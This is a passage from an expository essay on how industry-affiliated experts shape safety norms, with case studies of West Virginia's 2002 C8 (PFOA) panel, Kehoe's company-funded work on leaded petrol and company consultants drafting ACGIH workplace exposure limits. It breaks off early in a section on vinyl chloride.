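# The role of industry-affiliated experts in setting safety norms for emerging technologies

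## What industry-affiliated experts are and why rule-makers use them

Industry-affiliated experts are specialists who help write safety rules for the products of a firm that they work for, receive money from or partly own. They include company staff and professors who own shares in a firm or consult for it. They have shaped limits on workplace chemicals, rules for genetic engineering, inspections of nuclear plants and, recently, codes of practice for artificial intelligence. Rule-makers turn to them because the people who make a new technology usually understand it first. Their role also causes concern, because the people who know most about a hazard often work for the firms that a strict rule would cost the most.

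In May 2002, for example, ten toxicologists met in Cincinnati for about eighteen hours over two days to decide how much C8 people in part of West Virginia could safely drink. 3M sold C8, now better known as PFOA, and DuPont had used it for more than fifty years at a plant near Parkersburg to make Teflon and other products. The chemical had reached a nearby public water supply, and no regulation set a limit for it. Two of the ten toxicologists had ties to DuPont: Gerald Kennedy was an employee and John Whysner was a consultant. John Butenhoff, who had directed research on the chemical for 3M and probably knew the newest data as well as anyone present, attended as a guest without a vote. The minutes, in the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (C8) Assessment of Toxicity Team (CATT) Report* (2002), don't identify who made each comment or how each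 member voted. The chair closed the meeting to the public because it was part of an enforcement action. The panel settled on a limit of 150 parts per billion (ppb) in drinking water.

That number is a safety norm, meaning a shared rule on acceptable risk or practice, whether binding or not. Safety norms include exposure limits, guidelines, codes of conduct, technical standards and published principles. This one bound only DuPont, which had promised in a November 2001 consent order (a negotiated legal agreement with the state) to meet whatever levels the panel set until federal guidance replaced them.

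### Ties and roles

Kennedy's tie to DuPont was employment, the easiest kind to see. Consultancy is looser and can extend to whole firms. Before the panel met, DuPont hired the consulting firm ENVIRON to review the toxicology of C8. ENVIRON's draft of November 2001 proposed a drinking-water value of 210 ppb, but the state's toxicologist, Dee Ann Staats, questioned some of its assumptions. Regulators then adopted a stopgap value of 14 ppb from ENVIRON's final report of January 2002. The firm's two values, produced about two months apart, differed by a factor of fifteen, which gives some idea of how much such values depend on the assumptions behind them.

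Research funding is harder to spot, because the recipient may work at a university and feel independent. Shares and patents give their owners a stake in a technology's success even when no company directs them. The prospect of a later industry job is another tie. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice president at a regulated company. The book adds that such a story makes undue influence plausible but does not prove it.

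Any of these ties can be a conflict of interest, meaning that it could bias a person's judgement in a role, whether or not it does. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) also count an interest as a conflict if people could reasonably perceive it as compromising the expert's independence. But the Commission's *Guidance for filling in the declaration of interests (DOI) form* tells applicants that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. Officials have to consider its nature, its size and how far it bears on the subject at hand.

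What a tied expert does in the process matters at least as much as the tie. There are four roles worth keeping apart:

1. Giving evidence means supplying data and explaining it, which was presumably why the panel invited Butenhoff.
2. Drafting means choosing the studies, the options and the words. In Cincinnati this job fell to a nonprofit group, Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (TERA), whose staff picked the candidate studies, prepared the tables and wrote the minutes. They had also worked out suggested values in advance, and they kept these from most of the panel until the meeting so as not to steer it. They evidently knew how much power a first draft carries.
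3. Voting means deciding. DuPont's two people held two votes of ten, under a rule of consensus if possible and majority if not.
4. Checking compliance means finding out afterwards whether firms obey. DuPont had members on a second team, which measured how far C8 had spread in the groundwater, though the state kept the judgement of compliance for its own divisions.

Some industries use a self-regulatory organisation, a body they run or fund to write rules for their members and to check and enforce compliance, with or without government supervision.

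A rule-maker can allow an expert some roles and refuse others. Under the European Commission's rules, officials may keep an expert with a conflict of interest in a group but bar that person from drafting, or from discussing or voting on particular items. Withdrawing from a decision in this way, usually called recusal, lets a committee hear what a company scientist knows without giving the company a vote.

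### Speaking for oneself and speaking for a firm

The Commission's rules distinguish three classes of member. Individuals appointed in a personal capacity speak for no employer. They must act independently and in the public interest, and they must declare their interests in a form that the Commission publishes. Companies, trade unions, campaign groups and universities can join as organisations and send representatives to speak for them. The third class is individuals who represent an interest that several organisations share. If officials find that an applicant for a personal-capacity role has a conflict of interest, they can reject the application, restrict the person's role, or appoint the person openly to represent a shared interest.

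The position was less clear in Cincinnati. The minutes list Kennedy under DuPont's name and describe a federal scientist as representing the state health department, but all ten voted on the same terms.

The label determines whom a member answers to in meetings, but it does not change who pays the member's salary. An engineer who speaks "personally" about her employer's main product still has to face her manager the following week. The label also does not determine how many seats each side gets. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) complained that the reforms left big business free to dominate the groups, a complaint that better declarations of interest would not address.

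### The case for including them

The best argument for using industry-affiliated experts is that firms have information nobody has published. All the human studies of C8 that the panel examined concerned 3M workers. The panel could set only an interim level for C8 in air at the meeting because the calculation needed more data. DuPont later supplied measurements of particle size. A committee that excluded the companies entirely would have had much less evidence to work with.

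Firms also know what is feasible. DuPont had pledged to halve its overall C8 emissions by the end of 2003, and by June 2002 it had installed a new scrubber and raised the height of its main stack. A regulator can require a plant to halve its emissions without help, but the plant's engineers are better placed to judge whether a scrubber will achieve that.

Involving industry experts can also make companies more willing to comply, because a company that helped to make a rule will find it awkward to attack that rule later. DuPont agreed to accept the panel's levels before they were set, for a chemical that no rule yet covered. It is not known whether DuPont would have signed the agreement without its two seats on the panel.

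In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach summarises the political scientist Nolan McCarty's formal model of the argument from knowledge. In the model, firms in a complex field profit from knowing more than their regulator, and a legislature may end up preferring an agency that sympathises with the firms. Wallach doubts the model's assumptions that enough spending will reveal a rule's true effects and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second doubt seems to me especially serious for a new technology, because its makers, too, may be wrong about its dangers.

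### The case against

The obvious objection to using these experts is that judgement can be biased even when everyone is honest. James Kwak, whose work Wallach also summarises, describes how regulators come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to those with high status and avoid conflict with those they meet face to face. If he is right, a company scientist can influence a committee without voting. Researchers have tried to measure how financial ties affect votes on medical panels.

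Control of data is a separate problem, and it can mislead even an impartial committee. The Cincinnati panel discussed a study of 3M workers that had found six deaths from prostate cancer, four of them among exposed men. One panellist cited an update that found only one of the four had been exposed. Nobody gave the panel the study report. The update may well have been correct, but the other members had to take it on trust.

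Experts can also frame a risk too narrowly. The panel first agreed on a daily dose that it judged unlikely to cause appreciable harm over a lifetime, 0.004 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day, that is 0.28 milligrams a day, or 0.14 milligrams per litre (140 ppb), close to the published limit of 150 ppb. This calculation allots the whole daily dose to drinking water. The Environmental Working Group (EWG), a campaign organisation, objected that people also took in C8 through food and air. It calculated that counting those sources and protecting fetuses and children would have made the limit 15 to 100 times stricter.

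In a news release that November, West Virginia DEP (2002) replied that it had cut no corners and that its ten toxicologists had over 200 years of combined experience. But EWG's charge concerned what the calculation left out, not the toxicologists' competence. It is less clear that DuPont's people were to blame for the omission. The state described its method as a standard one from a regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while EWG called it a major departure from EPA practice.

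The last objection is that established firms may favour rules that keep rivals out. Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for federal regulation of tobacco, and Wallach finds it easy to read this as an attempt to hinder upstart competitors. But it can be too easy to infer this motive. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued the cost it imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American rule would explain the standard's survival equally well.

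### Telling capture from honest agreement

People often call this "regulatory capture", loosely meaning that a rule-making body serves the firms it governs instead of the public. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls for a more rigorous use of the term. Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly, as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest by the industry's own intent and action. Because their definition requires intent and action, it excludes a rule that just happens to suit a firm.

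Their definition leads to three tests. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms that others could disprove. They should also show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Capture is weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with none or with a complete replacement. It may add rules that shut out competitors, or it may weaken protective rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

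In the C8 case, the panel's 2002 figure for drinking water was 150 ppb, at least fifty times looser than DuPont's internal guideline of 1 or 3 ppb from the early 1990s. West Virginia DEP explained that the guideline rested on a single two-week inhalation study, whereas the panel had examined all the research since. Federal levels later became much stricter. The EPA's advisory level was 0.4 ppb in 2009 and 0.07 ppb in 2016, according to The Intercept's *With New PFOA Drinking Water Advisory, Dozens of Communities Suddenly Have Dangerous Water* (2016). The enforceable limit in EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* is 0.004 ppb (4 parts per trillion), which is 37,500 times stricter than the panel's figure. But these later levels drew on later research, so they cannot show that anyone deliberately skewed the 2002 figure.

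Some of the evidence suggests that the panel was not captured. Government scientists held five of the ten votes and TERA's staff three. The panel rejected a study author's view that certain changes in the ovaries and testes of rats had little or nothing to do with C8. In another study, it treated the lowest dose as harmful to male rats, although nobody had examined their tissue at that dose. A panel serving DuPont's interests is unlikely to have done either. Capture is therefore unproven by Carpenter and Moss's tests, and it is harder to prove or rule out because the minutes omit names.

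Wallach notes that a business that corrupts a process and one that wins an argument fairly can produce the same statistical pattern. Better evidence would have to come from inside the process. One could give the same data to experts without industry ties and see whether they reach a similar figure, compare what a company's scientists wrote privately with what they told the committee, or check successive drafts to see when a number changed and who asked for the change. Votes recorded by name would show whether members with industry ties regularly chose the laxer option. If they sometimes voted against their employer's interest, and outsiders with full access to the data came to much the same answer, honest agreement would be the better explanation.

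### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each case, from leaded petrol in the 1920s to the AI standards body planned in 2026:

1. Who drafted the norm? By the time a committee votes, the drafters have usually narrowed the choice.
2. What ties did the experts disclose? A tie that emerges years later does more damage than one that everybody knew about.
3. Who held the data, and could anyone outside the firms check it?
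4. Who could overrule the drafters? For C8 it was the EPA, whose guidance would supersede the panel's levels.
5. What happened to trust afterwards? The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, writing in Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025), looked back at nuclear secrecy, forensic science and the biologists' Asilomar meeting of 1975, and concluded that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn it.

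## Leaded petrol: one company-funded laboratory as the authority on harm

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid compound that oil companies mixed into petrol for much of the twentieth century to stop engines knocking. An engine knocks when its fuel burns far too fast, which happens more readily when the piston compresses the mixture more before the spark. Charles Kettering, who directed research at General Motors, wanted higher compression because high-compression engines waste less fuel. In the early 1920s his chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to ordinary petrol let engines run at higher compression without knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in a few American markets in February 1923, and in 1924 General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it.

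Physicians already knew that lead was an industrial poison. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), describe an October 1922 letter in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the risk, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

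General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes, and each new version of the contract gave the companies more control. At first the bureau agreed not to issue progress reports to the press. By June 1924 it had to submit its manuscripts to General Motors for comment, and from August it needed Ethyl's approval to publish. In July 1924, months before the bureau published anything, a company research director told the American Medical Association that the study would find no danger.

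Late in October 1924, five of the 49 people who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and another 35 developed tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Men had also died at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant, and counts made at the time put total deaths at between ten and fifteen. The US Bureau of Mines released its reassuring preliminary findings the day after the fifth New Jersey death, but New York City, Philadelphia and other places still banned leaded petrol.

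### The conference of May 1925

The dead men had handled the concentrated compound, but exhaust fumes might also slowly poison everyone else. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called companies, health experts and labour groups to Washington on 20 May 1925 to discuss both dangers. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he opened by saying that no federal law let his service control such a product, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities could restrict it.

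Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had measured exhaust gases in streets and garages, calculated that leaded petrol would cause a man on New York's streets to inhale about half a milligram of lead a day, and garage workers more. He based this on exhaust carrying about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide, street air holding about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and a man breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. He cited an estimate that one milligram of lead a day would almost certainly cause poisoning, but conceded that people would inhale less if some of the lead stuck in the muffler.

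Alice Hamilton, professor of industrial medicine at Harvard and a leading American authority on lead, doubted that precautions could work outside a factory. Like her colleague David Edsall, she asked how anyone would control conditions across the whole country. She knew of no lead trade that had become entirely safe, and she urged chemists to find a substitute. British chemists had replaced a toxic aircraft varnish in 1917, during the war, after twelve deaths. Kettering himself had told the conference that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock, though most of the petrol supply did not.

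Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old physician from the University of Cincinnati, replied for the other side. He said that Ethyl had already stopped selling the concentrated fluid to garages, and that it would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard from the petrol or its exhaust. Until then, he argued, people should not discard such a useful material because of opinions.

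In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data" on Environmental Lead Poisoning*, Nriagu (1998) treats this as the founding statement of a rule that governed lead for about four decades. Critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. Nriagu draws on the historian Alan Loeb to explain why this suited Ethyl. The company would have been right to sell leaded petrol if it proved harmless, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years, while the public bore the damage. Because lead poisons slowly, the rule also gave a great advantage to whoever ran the long studies.

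Some at the conference wanted the reverse. The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated 39 survivors of the New Jersey disaster reported that some had lead in their stools but no detectable symptoms. He suspected that a person could be poisoned without showing it, and proposed withholding leaded petrol until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Most health officials disagreed. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in city health statistics to justify a ban. Nobody can conclusively prove that a substance never harms anyone, so a workable rule has to settle how much evidence is enough and who must gather it.

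The list of participants did not make clear who worked for whom. The Public Health Service listed Kehoe under the Cincinnati College of Medicine, although he became Ethyl's medical director that spring. He did disclose his "association" with the company when he spoke. Emery Hayhurst, listed under Ohio's health department, had signed a letter the previous September as a consultant to Ethyl. Rosner and Markowitz found that he had also written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* vouching for leaded petrol's "complete safety", and had secretly passed a labour group's criticisms of the Bureau of Mines report to a federal official.

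### Seven months and 252 men

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to study the public hazard, using only public money, and to report by January if possible. Ethyl suspended sales in the same month as the conference. The critics seemed to have won, because university scientists, rather than the company, would now judge the product.

The committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati:

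| Group | Number of men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The drivers in the first group had used leaded petrol for about two years. The committee reported in January 1926, about seven months after the conference, that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

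The committee's members knew the study was too short. One of them, the public health professor C.-E. A. Winslow, wrote on a draft of the report that he wanted it to say there had not been time for a more extensive study. In the final report, the committee warned that even the slight storage of lead seen in the men studied might in time cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease in susceptible people. It urged Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General. The draft rules for the states, *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, were also open to change as research continued.

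Newspapers and the public nonetheless took the report to mean that leaded petrol was safe. Sales resumed in 1926, and the publicly funded follow-up never happened. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies, under the Public Health Service's supervision. He did those studies for Ethyl and found no hazard. *The House That Robert A. Kehoe Built* (1966), a history by Campbell, a member of Kehoe's staff, states that the committee had recommended research at industry's expense, but the passage that Rosner and Markowitz quote from the committee's report recommends public funding.

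### Kehoe's posts and his sponsors

Kehoe began working on tetraethyl lead in May 1924, when Midgley came to Cincinnati for help with the poisonings at Dayton. Within about a year, Kehoe was medical director of Ethyl and a consultant to DuPont, while keeping his university post. Ethyl, DuPont and the refrigerator maker Frigidaire later gave the university $130,000 to build and equip a laboratory for him. It opened in 1930 as the Kettering Laboratory, named after the General Motors research chief. According to Nriagu, the lead industry financed most of Kehoe's research and paid his salary, apart from a dollar a year from the university.

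This arrangement did not give the companies a formal veto like the one Ethyl had obtained over the Bureau of Mines. Campbell says that the laboratory's staff decided what to publish, under agreements that protected the university's academic rights, but she also compares the laboratory's relationship with its sponsors to that of a physician with a patient. By July 1965 the staff had produced 635 publications and about 700 reports to the companies that paid for the work.

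Officials who wanted a second opinion on lead had almost nobody to ask outside Kehoe's laboratory. In an undated letter to the university's president that Nriagu quotes, Kehoe himself called the laboratory "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead and said it had wide influence on those responsible for public hygiene.

### The balance experiments

Kehoe's case for safety rested heavily on balance experiments, which measured how much lead a volunteer took in and how much left the body, mostly in urine and faeces. He concluded that in most instances the two amounts came to match, so lead did not accumulate indefinitely. From further studies in exposure chambers, he put the safe concentration of lead in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. The lead industry used the same idea of a safe concentration to manage its factories, through the workplace limit for lead.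 In 1966, Kehoe told the Senate that lead poisoning in infants and very young children had not been found below 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood.

A balance, however, shows only that the amount of lead in the body has stopped changing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the body gets rid of a fixed fraction *k* of its lead each day. If a person takes in an amount *I* daily, the burden *B* settles where *kB* = *I*, or *B* = *I*/*k*. If the intake doubles, the body reaches a new balance at twice the burden. To find out whether that burden does harm, researchers need to compare people who carry a lot of lead with people who carry very little.

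Kehoe never found a comparison group that had not been exposed to lead. His first comparison subjects were workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead directly. When he found lead in their blood, he concluded that it was a normal constituent of the human body. Critics objected that the plant had contaminated these men too, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, where he found lead in both the people and their dishes. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that Mexican tableware is a well-known source of lead and says Kehoe dismissed the finding about the dishes "offhandedly".

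An earlier warning came at the 1925 conference, where Kehoe had to explain why the control animals in one of his experiments had absorbed lead. He blamed returned cans of concentrated fluid, which had overflowed from nearby storerooms into the animals' room. He may have been right, but his explanation shows how easily a laboratory that worked with lead could expose its control group to it. According to Needleman, lead in the laboratory's air, instruments and reagents also raised the baseline of all its measurements.

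Kehoe's threshold also depended on how he defined poisoning. He required clear clinical signs, so a child with slightly impaired learning and no other symptoms would have counted as unharmed.

### Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth and kept finding more lead in his samples than theory predicted. To get rid of the contamination, he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where researchers wore gowns and masks. He then began to suspect that the lead in his reagents came from widespread contamination of the planet.

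In a 1965 article in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson used geochemical reasoning to estimate how much lead people and air would contain without mining and industry. He estimated that natural air held about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air then held more than 1 microgram, roughly 2,000 times as much. He also estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Patterson obtained other samples with little or no industrial lead from Greenland ice cores, bodies buried before the Iron Age and tuna from deep Pacific water. Kehoe's villagers were supposed to have provided samples of this kind.

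Patterson objected to the word "normal" for the lead levels that Kehoe measured and proposed "typical" instead, because a level could be common without being natural or harmless. This distinction removed the main support for Kehoe's argument, but it did not prove that typical levels made anyone ill. Patterson inferred that they probably did harm, and firm evidence of harm to children came later.

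The journal had asked Kehoe to review the article. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication, partly so that readers could see the article's faults. He also conceded that nobody could ignore the issue. Kehoe believed humans had adapted to environmental lead, but Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for that. Patterson later told Needleman that Ethyl's representatives had tried to buy him with research money, and that he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after he refused. Needleman's source is a letter Patterson wrote in 1992, so this account gives only Patterson's side.

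The two men testified a week apart in June 1966, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe claimed more experience in the field "than anyone else alive" and said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since 1937. Patterson cited figures showing a rise in the same city, which came from the National Air Sampling Network and not from Kehoe's laboratory. Needleman adds that Kehoe's team took a larger share of its samples from industrial sites in the early years than later, which may explain the downward trend in its figures.

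Patterson also told the senators that blood lead averaged about 0.17 parts per million in cities and 0.11 outside them. Kehoe's threshold for young children works out at 0.8 parts per million, nearly five times the city average. By Kehoe's standard, an ordinary city dweller was far from being poisoned. Patterson rejected that standard, arguing that harm increases continuously with exposure and that classical lead poisoning is only the extreme case.

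### The slow removal of lead

Kehoe remained influential after the hearings. In 1970 the EPA funded a study of airborne lead by the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy appointed Kehoe as a consultant and left Patterson off the committee. It also asked a DuPont scientist to write the sections on adult epidemiology and on lead compounds such as tetraethyl lead, which the scientist had long maintained was harmless. When a consultant complained, an Academy official answered that members served as individuals, not as representatives of their organisations, but did not address the DuPont scientist's role in drafting the text. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised blood lead.

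By then American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*. The EPA issued rules limiting lead in petrol in 1973. A second Academy committee, in 1980, included Patterson and printed his dissent as a chapter. Average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the time Needleman wrote in 1998. Governments also cut other sources of lead in those years, but Needleman attributes most of the fall to the removal of lead from petrol. Meanwhile, better studies found effects on children's psychological performance at lower and lower levels of lead.

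### Was Kehoe's science the best available?

Kehoe's defenders have a reasonable case about factories. His rules for handling the concentrated fluid replaced methods that had killed people, and Campbell claims that mixing it with petrol never caused another case of poisoning in the United States or Canada. A tribute by his colleague William Ashe, printed with her history, says that no other data on natural lead matched Kehoe's in accuracy or volume. More than thirty years after the deaths, Kehoe wrote in *Tetraethyl Lead* that industry had found satisfactory controls for all the occupational hazards. These are judgements by Kehoe and his associates, but his critics had no comparable measurements before the 1960s. In 1925 Henderson had a calculation and Hamilton had long experience of lead, but neither had spent years following people exposed to exhaust.

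The defence is weaker when applied to the general public. Kehoe's data could be the best in the country because the government had declined to pay for any others, but they were not good enough to support his conclusion. His critics told him that his comparison groups were contaminated, and he himself had found lead in the Mexican dishes. Yet he told Muskie's subcommittee that there was "not the slightest evidence" of an increase in the lead that motorists and traffic policemen breathed, when he could have reported that he did not know how much lead an unexposed person would have in their body.

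A second, publicly funded laboratory could have spent many years following people exposed to leaded petrol, as the 1926 committee asked. It could also have included children and looked for harm short of classical poisoning. An independent team that analysed the Mexican dishes would have had no reason to understate their importance. No laboratory could have produced Patterson's results in 1930, because his methods came decades later. But once the National Air Sampling Network existed, its rival measurements let Patterson answer Kehoe's claim about Cincinnati within a week.

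The second laboratory would have needed the right to publish without a company's approval as well as government money. The Bureau of Mines was a public body, yet it gave Ethyl a veto over its papers. Patterson complained in 1966 that the Public Health Service had worked with the lead industry on a study of three cities. Even with an independent laboratory, politicians might have kept leaded petrol for the sake of the car industry. Rosner and Markowitz think that economic pressure swayed even the university scientists of 1925, who agreed to answer a long-term question with a short-term study. The most likely gain is that officials would have heard much earlier that experts disagreed about the danger. They would then have had to defend continued sales as a gamble with public health, without being able to cite the country's only lead laboratory as proof of safety.

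## Workplace chemical limits: company staff as consultants to the committee

Factories that used lead tried to keep the amount in the air below a fixed limit, and they did the same with hundreds of other chemicals. The most widely used limits are Threshold Limit Values (TLVs). ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a TLV as a concentration in workplace air that the committee behind it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day, over a working lifetime, without harming their health. Most limits are averages over an eight-hour shift, and some are ceilings that the concentration should never exceed.

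Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association with no formal ties to the US government. *The TLV Journey* (Arnold and Illies, 2016) traces the committee to a subcommittee that ACGIH approved in 1941. The committee has issued annual lists of chemical limits since 1946. ACGIH's first members were federal, state and local officials, but academics and well-known industry consultants joined within a few years.

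The committee had very little data of its own. Castleman and Ziem (1988) explain in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* that no federal agency regulated hazards across general industry before 1971, and state agencies had few staff and little money. University specialists depended on companies for research funds, consulting work and jobs for their students. The companies knew the most about how exposure affected workers, and no law required them to share what they knew.

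Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee for years, described how it worked with industry in *Current Problems of Setting Occupational Exposure Standards*. Members met company doctors and hygienists to review their experience when nobody had published the data. If reports existed, the committee took whatever action industry and ACGIH had "mutually agreed upon" by letter. In 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". He also invited companies to send data anonymously through a repository, but almost nothing useful arrived. An association of industrial physicians had worried that lawyers might subpoena the documents in damage suits.

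### How a voluntary list became law

The early lists were voluntary. That changed after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970, which created a federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA needed rules quickly, so Congress let it adopt existing federal and "national consensus" standards for a short period without the usual rule-making procedure. *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) describes how OSHA took standards that already applied to government contractors under the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act and made them mandatory for employers generally. About 400 chemical limits became law in this way, most of them from ACGIH's 1968 list.

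OSHA had finished setting the limits by June 1971, according to The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, which says it would probably have been hard to set so many any other way. That is a fair defence of the decision, but the decision also gave legal force, without a hearing on any of them, to figures that unpaid volunteers had chosen partly on the basis of private letters from manufacturers.

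West Germany adopted the committee's list in 1955, and it influenced limits in Britain, Japan and much of western Europe. By September 1988, 37 American states had based air quality standards on it, according to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News' *Standards to Protect the Public*, although the committee had set its limits for workers, not whole communities.

The law also made the limits hard to change. OSHA had to go through full rule-making for any change, and in nearly two decades it completed only 13 rules, covering 26 substances. ACGIH, meanwhile, revised its list every year. By 1987 ACGIH had stricter limits than the law for 234 substances, and it listed another 168 that OSHA did not regulate.

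### Consultants who drafted

In 1970, the year of the Act, the committee took on V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, as a "liaison member", with his colleague Theodore Torkelson as his alternate. James Morgan, an industrial hygienist at DuPont, joined in 1972. ACGIH listed such people as consultants and said they did not officially vote.

But the company consultants did draft justifications for the limits. ACGIH publishes a written justification for each limit in a companion volume called the *Documentation*. Castleman and Ziem obtained committee minutes from 1972 to 1976 and found that company representatives were primarily responsible for reviewing this material for their own firms' major products. Torkelson handled Dow's chlorinated solvents and pesticides. Morgan handled several DuPont products that caused or were suspected of causing cancer. Both men also sat on the four-member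 subcommittee on carcinogens.

Castleman and Ziem (1994) give a fuller count in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*. By 1988 the committee had assigned more than 40 Dow products to Torkelson and another 20 DuPont products to Morgan and Gerald Kennedy. Kennedy also handled C8. He wrote drafts for the ACGIH committee but had no vote, whereas on West Virginia's panel in 2002 he had a vote but an outside group wrote the drafts. The ACGIH arrangement probably gave the companies more influence. A typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, and the members were unpaid, had their own drafts to prepare and did not check one another's citations. In the late 1980s the committee had about $30,000 a year and spent most of it on travel and hotels.

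### Letters that nobody could find

For their 1988 article, the independent health consultants Castleman and Ziem read the justification for every chemical in the 1986 *Documentation*. They noted each reference to an unpublished letter, company report or conversation, and judged whether it had been important in setting the limit or deciding whether to classify the substance as a carcinogen. They used no fixed criteria and accepted that other experts would produce slightly different lists. Where the *Documentation* named a person but no employer, they searched professional directories and old publications and telephoned retired committee members.

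They counted 104 substances, on a list of fewer than 600, for which unpublished company communications were important in setting the limit. For 15 of these, the communications were the sole basis. Robinson and colleagues later overstated this finding, writing that all 104 limits rested on nothing more than unpublished allegations. For 25 of the other 89, the *Documentation* did not reveal that the source worked for a company.

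Castleman and Ziem then tried to get the originals. New Jersey's health department had already asked ACGIH and the companies for papers on 67 substances, and the pair also searched old committee files kept by federal employees in Cincinnati. They found far fewer than half of the documents. Nine of the 17 companies approached sent old material or commented on their work. Dow was asked about 33 chemicals and sent nothing. ACGIH had no files, and its board refused to release minutes from the previous ten years. Stokinger told Castleman and Ziem that companies had given some of the information only by telephone.

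What did turn up was often thin:

- For zinc stearate, the *Documentation* cited the rubber industry's observation that many years of inhaling the dust had done no harm. B.F. Goodrich, the source, replied that there had been no organised study of exposed workers.
- For ethylenimine, which caused cancer in animals, the committee wrote that industrial experience "has been good". The entire basis was a Dow doctor's account of a telephone call in which the medical director of a German manufacturer said that a study of 144 workers had found no evidence of cancer.
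- For dicyclopentadienyl iron, the *Documentation* recorded that a DuPont study of six rats had caused no deaths. DuPont's report also showed shrunken testicles in all six. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee.

None of this proves that the 104 limits were too high, since what a company doctor told the committee by telephone may have been correct. Castleman and Ziem also did not compare limits drafted by company staff with the rest of the list, which would have been a better test of bias. But a DuPont memo of September 1966, which they quoted in 1994, suggests that the data reaching the committee were not a fair sample. It records a reminder to staff that reporting data to ACGIH was "particularly important" where DuPont thought a limit too strict. If companies report mainly in those cases, even accurate data will push a committee towards looser limits.

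Some committee members had complained about industry influence. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, wrote to Stokinger when he retired in 1975 that volunteers sitting still had found the limit for ethylene glycol intolerable within minutes. He believed an industry representative had recommended that limit, and added that such representatives often proposed limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action. Hector Blejer resigned in 1980 after ten years on the committee, in protest at "an increasingly stronger pro-industry bias", especially among the consultants.

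### Vinyl chloride, from 500 parts per million to 5

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In 1959, when its limit was 500 parts per million (ppm), Dow's experiments found microscopic liver damage in rabbits that had repeatedly breathed 200 ppm. The case study *Vinyl Chloride* quotes a letter that Rowe then sent to his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich. He was confident that inhaling 500 ppm every working day would cause "rather appreciable injury", and he asked the recipient to keep this opinion in confidence.

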